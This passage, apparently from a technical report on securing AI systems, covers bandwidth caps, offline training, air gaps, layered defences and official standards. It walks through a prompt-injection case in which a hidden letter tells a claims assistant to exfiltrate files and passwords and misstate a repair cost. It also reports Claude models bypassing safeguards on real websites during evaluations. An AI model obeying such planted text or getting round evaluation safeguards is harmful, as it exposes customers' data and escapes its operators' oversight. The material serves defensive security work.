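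Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring the behaviour of models adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the monitored runs, with large differences between workloads. Counting the bytes that leave a network takes far less computing.

#### Setting the cap

The cap has to apply to the combined traffic of all the machines that hold the weights. If 50 servers could each send 10 megabits per second, an intruder who controlled all of them could send a different part of the weights from each one and transfer a terabyte in less than four and a half hours.

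A patient intruder might stay well below the bandwidth cap. Sending out a terabyte at 1 megabit per second takes about three months, and the traffic may be hard to tell from ordinary answers to customers. The operator can also limit the total sent over a longer period, such as 2 gigabytes a day to any one destination, and investigate whenever traffic to a destination approaches that limit.

The insurer would hardly notice a low cap on its inference server. Its 5,000 replies a day, at 4 kilobytes each, total 20 megabytes, which take 16 seconds to send at 10 megabits per second. A laboratory that regularly moves new model versions between data centres can't wait nine days for each transfer. It needs a separate route for them, with encryption, a fixed destination and approval by more than one person, and that route becomes an obvious target for attackers.

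In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on the rate of outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights, but it did not say how low they were. OpenAI's technical report describes volumetric detection on approved connections, which raises an alarm when too much data passes but does not necessarily slow it down. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* lists "egress controls" among the company's basic defences, a term that covers anything from an allowlist to a bandwidth cap.

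### Training and testing without the live internet

Many evaluations used to give models live internet access because the models need to learn to search, browse and fill in forms, and to show that they can. In October 2026 both companies cut back on this access.

OpenAI no longer lets frontier models use the internet during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). Diario TI reports that most evaluations are also offline now. OpenAI had paused frontier training after the incident of 20 September and resumed it on 1 October. It intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said which safeguards would be enough.

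The models now practise in what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a large collection of stored and indexed web pages. They still have browsers, tools for operating a computer and environments for running code, but they can communicate only with approved agents. The system keeps some connections to outside networks, which OpenAI needs to run and monitor the experiments. Those connections need the same restrictions and tests as any other permitted service.

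Stored pages make test results easier to compare because every model sees the same web. But a stored page can't process an order or show today's news, so a developer learns less about how an agent would handle a real shop or a website that has just changed. The collection may also contain instructions that somebody planted on a page before OpenAI copied it. A model could follow them offline, though it would have much less chance of sending anything out.

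Anthropic made a similar change after a wider review found that Claude models had misused real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* says the company has restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company has also moved some public evaluations offline and stopped using others.

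Anthropic also changed its web tools to detect and block unsafe actions. In tests, its detection and blocking tools blocked all the cases from the review. This result is encouraging but weak, because the company already knew about those cases and new ones may look different.

### Air gaps

An air-gapped machine has no network connection to the outside, so people carry data in and out on disks or other physical media. A wrong firewall rule or a flaw in a permitted service can't expose the machine to the internet. A remote intruder can't reach it even if its software has a known bug. This matters because patches arrive late when somebody has to carry them in.

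OpenAI has supported a weaker form of this idea for some time. The company proposed that AI systems should be able to work offline, isolated from untrusted networks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. Building a whole laboratory that way is much harder. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that research teams would have to work at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would be worth it.

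Anthropic said in a May 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototype environments to show how its main work would run under extreme security, and had looked at which systems would take longest to change for air-gapped operation. It ran real workloads in these environments to measure how much slower its staff would work, but has not published the result.

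The company plans to move some inference into isolated environments soon. Inference is probably easier to isolate than research, because an inference server does the same job all day, while researchers constantly need new data, software and tools. But a fully disconnected server could serve only people at the same site, so a service for outside customers still needs at least one guarded connection.

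An air gap also makes physical security more important. A terabyte that would take 9.3 days to send through a capped connection fits on a drive an employee can carry out in a pocket. Anthropic's prototype did not focus on physical controls, but in October the company added the physical security of its data centres to its goals for July 2027.

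## Combining the controls: coverage, evidence and official standards

Few companies can disconnect a model completely, so most have to combine several controls that each leave gaps. How well a combination works depends on the attack and on whether the controls can fail together.

### An assistant that reads documents and runs code

Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples builds an assistant for its claims assessors. The insurer downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and runs it on its own server. The assistant searches policy documents, claim files and customers' letters. It can also email customers, and it can write and run short programs, for example to add up repair invoices.

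The insurer chooses these controls:

- The server loads only safetensors files with the developer's valid signature, and the insurer pins all other software by hash.
- The inference server has a private address behind a gateway, and each assessor has their own login.
- The search returns only passages that the assessor may read, and a classifier checks customers' letters before the model reads them.
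- Each program runs in a new gVisor sandbox that holds the files for one claim. It has no passwords, no network and no access to the GPU.
- A broker outside the sandbox sends the emails, and only to the address on the claim.
- A firewall on a separate machine refuses all other outbound connections.

Anyone can download the same model, so the insurer has little reason to spend money on preventing weight theft or extraction. It has more reason to if it fine-tunes the model on its own letters, because the new weights could reveal what the letters contain.

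The insurer also has more to do than a company that rents a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides responsibility for an agent's security among the model's developer, the company that deploys the agent, the suppliers of tools and outside services, and the users. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to resist prompt injection but can't patch the insurer's server or watch for attacks there, so the insurer has to do both.

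| Attack | Controls that can stop or limit it | A control that doesn't help | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Backdoor tests, few permissions for the assistant | Signature | A backdoor that no test triggers |
| Prompt injection | Classifier, sandbox, broker, firewall | Logins | False answers, misuse of permitted tools |
| Model extraction | Logins, query limits | Sandbox | Little harm, because the weights are public |
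| Weight theft | Firewall, bandwidth cap | Query limits | Little harm, unless the insurer has fine-tuned the model |
| Leakage of training data | Leaving private letters out of fine-tuning | Permissions on the index | Leaks from the developer's own training data |
| Supply-chain compromise | Signature, pinned versions, a waiting period for new releases | Classifier | Malware that the genuine publisher signed |
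| Ordinary exploitation of software | Patching, private address, sandbox | Signature | An unknown flaw, used by someone inside the network |

### A malicious letter

A customer uploads a letter about a damaged boat. The letter contains instructions, in white type on a white background, for the assistant to collect every file and password it can find, send them to a web address, and give the repair cost as €9,400. The genuine invoice is for €4,900.

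The classifier checks the letter first. If it flags the letter, an assessor reviews it and the attack ends. But the classifier could miss the letter, as Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email.

An assessor later asks the assistant to add up the repair costs and email the customer the result. The search finds the letter, and the model reads the hidden text. In the worst case, it follows the instructions there and writes a program that searches for files and passwords and tries to contact the attacker's web address. The program finds only the files for this claim, and the connection fails. To reach anything else, it would need a flaw in gVisor and a way past the host's remaining defences, and the firewall would still block connections to the attacker's address.

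The email tool is a bigger problem. The broker sends messages only to the address on the claim, but here the claimant is the attacker, so the emails go to the attacker. If the model has also read an internal note that the insurer would settle for €7,000, it can put that figure in an email, and the broker will send it.

None of the insurer's six controls prevents this. The remedy is to label each document with who is allowed to read it, as in the data-tracking systems described earlier. The customer is not allowed to read the note, so the broker would block a message to the customer that draws on it. The insurer would probably not have noticed this gap from the table, because the table lists more controls for prompt injection than for any other attack.

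The labels don't stop the false repair cost either, because the customer is allowed to read their own claim and the assistant can state a wrong number without using a forbidden file or tool. An assessor who opens the invoice will notice the difference. If all invoices had the same format, ordinary software could read the amount and compare it with the model's total, but garages and boatyards use many formats.

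### How much protection layers add

Suppose three controls could each stop the same kind of attack, and each misses 10% of attempts. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three miss the same attempts, the share is 10%, and the second and third controls have added nothing.

Real controls usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose 1% of malicious letters get past all three controls for a shared reason, for instance because they read like normal correspondence. If each control misses 10% of malicious letters overall, it must miss about 9.1% of the rest. If those other failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³, or about 1.1%. That is about eleven times the 0.1% that would get through if all failures were independent.

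| Letters that defeat all three controls for the same reason | Letters that get through, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 50 |
| 10% | 100 |

Three classifiers trained on similar examples will probably fail on many of the same inputs. One flaw in a machine's kernel can defeat both a sandbox and a firewall program running on it, and a stolen administrator password may let an attacker switch off every control at once. The package service in OpenAI's July incident was a shared weakness of this kind.

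The insurer's classifier and firewall have less in common, because the classifier evaluates wording and the firewall checks a connection's destination. Polite wording in a letter therefore doesn't make the firewall any more likely to allow a connection. This is a good reason to add a different kind of control before buying a second classifier.

To measure the overlap, the insurer can test each control with the attacks that got past the one before. The combined miss rate is the first control's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on those remaining attacks, and so on. Multiplying miss rates from separate tests assumes that the controls fail independently.

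A percentage also describes some controls better than others. A classifier misses some letters, but a firewall rule either covers a destination or doesn't. A 10% figure for the firewall could only mean the chance that somebody configured it wrongly, and an attacker who finds the mistake can use it every time.

The number of layers differs by attack as well. The classifier, the sandbox and the firewall all help prevent the theft of other customers' files, but only the classifier and the assessor help prevent the false repair cost. If the classifier misses 10% of such letters and a busy assessor misses half of the wrong totals, 50 of 1,000 false amounts get through, assuming the failures are independent.

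### What the 2024 study found

The insurer would need realistic miss rates for this arithmetic, and Garraghan's 2024 study for the UK government shows how few existed. He searched for work published from January 2020 to January 2024 and included 67 publications, among them 30 academic papers, 18 government documents and 14 documents from technology companies. He left out formal standards because many were unfinished or behind paywalls.

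Besides the 45 recommendations, he found 23 reported vulnerabilities in AI systems in real use. He says less than 30% were actual security incidents, but his appendix labels seven of the 23 as incidents, which is just over 30%. The other 16 were demonstrations or red-team exercises, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

| What the reports offered as a remedy | Share |
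|---|---|
| Remedies that someone had tested and compared | 7% |
| Remedies inferred from academic work on similar models | 26% |
| Remedies without supporting evidence | 27% |
| No remedy | 40% |

These percentages cover attacks and recommendations together, so they can't be converted into a count of the 23 reports. A missing remedy also doesn't prove that nobody fixed the problem. Garraghan thinks it more likely that companies acted without telling the public.

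He names two cases in which someone examined remedies in a live system. The first was an actual attack using a fake package called "torchtriton", and the remedy was ordinary software maintenance, which meant removing the package and correcting the software's dependencies. The second was only a demonstration, against an anti-malware model from the security company Kaspersky, and the remedy was to detect manipulated files.

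The two incidents with the largest reported losses have no listed remedy. In China, fraudsters bought high-quality photographs of faces and turned them into videos that fooled the face recognition protecting a tax system. They then sent false invoices and collected $77 million. In California, a man filed 180 false unemployment claims using stolen identities and forged driving licences, which an automated identity check accepted. He withdrew at least $3.4 million.

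Both frauds used what researchers call evasion, in which an attacker supplies input that causes a model to produce a wrong result. Neither required access to the server, so a sandbox, encrypted memory or an outbound allowlist would not have prevented them.

Garraghan also found that the best-known frameworks, including those from OWASP, MITRE, NIST and Google, overlap considerably and sometimes cite each other. Several frameworks that recommend the same control may therefore be relying on the same experiment.

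The advice is often hard to match to an attack. For model extraction, OWASP and MITRE refer readers to general controls that include at least 16 recommendations on governance and data. Garraghan points out that encryption, for example, can't prevent extraction, because the model has to give its users readable answers.

### A broken defence that stayed on the list

The study's first technical recommendation is distillation, which competitors also use to copy models. To defend against evasion, the developer trains a second model on the probabilities that the first one assigns to each possible answer. For example, the second model learns that a picture is 80% likely to show a stop sign and 20% likely to show a speed limit sign, rather than just that it shows a stop sign. Developers hoped that small changes to a picture would then have less effect on the second model's answer.

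*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that attackers could get around distillation by slightly modifying their programs. These programs find harmful changes to a model's input by measuring how the model's answer responds to small adjustments. Distillation made this response very hard to measure, but the harmful changes still existed.

Garraghan notes that distillation has weaknesses and cites the 2016 paper, but he still lists distillation among the recommendations for evasion and poisoning. His appendix also shows that the report on Kaspersky's model suggested it in 2021, five years after that paper. A company using such a list could count distillation as a layer of defence, although it adds almost no protection against an attacker who knows about it.

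Lists like this would be more useful if each entry gave the date and result of the last test in which the attackers knew about the defence.

### Better evidence since 2025

The evidence has improved since the 2024 study, mainly because researchers now test more defences against attackers who adapt, and because companies have published detailed accounts of incidents. The GPUThor attack, for example, bypassed the error-correcting memory that had stopped GPUHammer. Several studies also measured the drawbacks of controls, such as the tasks that an agent no longer completes under CaMeL. The 2024 study offered little information of this kind.

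The incident reports are valuable because they show which control failed. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring worked but the automatic stop failed. A laboratory test of the monitoring alone would not have revealed that failure.

None of this evidence compares breach rates between companies with and without a particular control. Researchers also usually test controls one at a time, so the insurer can't look up how much its classifier, sandbox and firewall overlap.

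More lists don't fill these gaps. The collection by Saeri and colleagues shows what organisations propose but not how well it works. Four of the 13 frameworks they used don't connect their measures to any risk. Even familiar terms such as "red teaming" mean different things to different people, so two companies that both report red teaming may have done very different tests.

### What official texts require

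#### The UK code and the European standard

A year after Garraghan's study, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) set out 13 principles. Its provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the code is voluntary, so it does not legally oblige companies to meet even the requirements.

Several provisions concern the host system directly. One requires least privilege for an AI system's access to other systems. A developer that offers its model through an API must protect it against attacks, for example by limiting the request rate. Development and fine-tuning need separate environments, and training data that isn't public must stay inside them. Confidential weights need "proportionate protections".

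An auditor could check some of these provisions. If the insurer fine-tunes its model on claim letters, the auditor can search the live servers for copies of those letters. The provision on weights is much harder to test, because reasonable people may disagree about what is proportionate. The code also gives no number for the rate limit.

In the consultation on the code, 80% of respondents supported the UK government's plan. Many also wanted more detail on how to implement it, and some doubted that enough people had the necessary skills, according to the *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*. The government published an implementation guide with the final code.

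ETSI's European standard builds on the UK code and on earlier guidelines from British and US agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI adopted it in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. A companion document gives guidance on assessing whether a system conforms, which makes the standard more useful to an auditor than the code alone.

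The ETSI standard is also voluntary, although a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. Estonia's catalogue entry for it lists no related EU directive or regulation, so the insurer shouldn't assume that following the standard also satisfies the AI Act.

#### NIST's overlays

NIST maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use. An overlay is a set of controls selected from the catalogue for a particular purpose, with guidance on how to apply them. Waters (2025) reported in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* that NIST planned to write overlays for AI.

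The page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five uses of AI for which NIST plans overlays. The project took this name on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The insurer's assistant would need the overlays for generative models and for single agents, but on that date NIST offered only an outline for predictive models, such as those that forecast machine breakdowns. NIST had planned full drafts of the first two documents by the end of June 2026, and it expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

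The outline (NIST, 2026) works through 11 example controls. It assumes that the organisation has already implemented SP 800-53's ordinary set of controls for systems of moderate importance. Five of the examples belong to that set, including least privilege and vulnerability scanning. The other six go beyond it, and include preventing data theft across the network boundary.

For all 11, NIST keeps the existing requirement and adds an explanation for AI. Under least privilege, it suggests giving each training pipeline, inference service and monitoring agent its own identity and limiting its account to specific datasets, model files and computers. An auditor can test this by logging in with the account and trying to open anything outside those limits. For vulnerability scanning, NIST also specifies scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that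 the organisation sets.

NIST is also drafting a broader document, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary version for comment in December 2025.

#### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that Articles 9 to 15 apply mainly to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, and that Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cyber security.

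The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the duties for high-risk systems have new start dates. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The insurer's document assistant is probably not a high-risk system. But if the personnel department builds a tool on the same model to rank job applicants, that tool is high-risk. The insurer is then responsible for the tool's compliance, even though another company trained the model. Punzi and colleagues warn that a company in this position may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. An applicant's CV also comes from a stranger, so it could contain the same kind of hidden instruction as the boat letter.

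Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires cyber security appropriate to the risks. It mentions attacks such as data poisoning but sets no deadline for patches, no minimum isolation and no maximum success rate for attacks. Punzi and colleagues find that the Act's provisions leave room for interpretation, and offer guiding questions to help companies apply them.

#### RAND's security levels

RAND, a US research organisation, takes a different approach in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. It defines five levels of security for weights by the strongest attacker that the defences could probably stop:

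1. amateurs
2. professional attackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal groups and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable states
5. those states' highest-priority operations

The levels help a company decide how much protection it needs before it chooses controls. The insurer needs almost none for weights that anyone can download, but a laboratory that keeps its most capable model secret may aim for level 4 or 5. The levels are voluntary. The higher ones are difficult to verify because a company can't hire a state to run a high-priority operation against it, as it can hire testers who work like professional criminals.

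For an ordinary company, RAND's newer guide, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), is more practical. It covers AI systems of every type. Users answer questions about their system, and the tool suggests controls for it. The tool isn't meant to replace a compliance framework or legal advice.

| Text | Binding on the insurer? | Example of a requirement | Can an outsider test it? |
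|---|---|---|---|
| UK code | No | Private training data stays out of the live environment | Yes, by searching the live servers |
| ETSI standard | Only through a contract | The system has only the permissions its function needs | Yes, once the insurer has listed those permissions |
| NIST overlays | No, and unfinished | Each service has its own limited account | Yes, by trying to exceed the limits |
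| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Appropriate cyber security | Not from the wording alone |
| RAND's levels | No | The defences stop a given class of attacker | Only with equally capable testers |

### Whether AI needs its own controls

The UK government and ETSI justify separate documents for AI by pointing to risks that ordinary software doesn't have, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. ETSI (2026) calls AI a distinct challenge for cyber security. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, goes further and argues in *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026) that traditional security is becoming less effective because an AI system has no clear boundary between what it should and shouldn't do.

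One of the coalition's examples supports this well. In 2023, researchers obtained Bing Chat's confidential instructions by asking cleverly worded questions, which would not work on a conventional program. The coalition's example of Samsung engineers pasting secret source code into ChatGPT is weaker, because they could have leaked the code through any website with a text box, and a proxy that blocks uploads could have prevented the leak.

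Garraghan mostly takes the opposite view. He argues that AI is still software and data on a computer, that many of the attacks and remedies are familiar to security professionals, and that too much of the literature treats AI security as a separate subject. But he accepts that some attacks use entirely new methods and need new remedies. He runs a company that sells AI security, so he has no obvious commercial reason to play down how it differs from other computer security.

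NIST's outline also fits this view, since all its worked examples are existing controls with new explanations. But it covers only predictive models so far, and the overlays for generative models and agents may need more changes. Prompt injection in particular has no ordinary fix, and SC Media says operators can contain it but not remove it.

The example of the insurer's assistant partly supports both sides. Sandboxes, firewalls, logins and signatures existed before language models, and they kept the boat letter from exposing other customers' files. The major incidents of 2026 also began with familiar failures, such as a stolen token at Trivy, a flaw in OpenAI's package service and a wrong DNS setting. But the older controls didn't keep the internal note out of the email or correct the repair cost.

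NIST's assumption that ordinary controls come first therefore makes sense for the insurer. A classifier that detects hidden instructions is of little use on a server that strangers can reach without a login. Once the ordinary controls work, the insurer can spend money on the classifier, on labels that follow documents through the assistant, and on giving assessors enough time to check the amounts.
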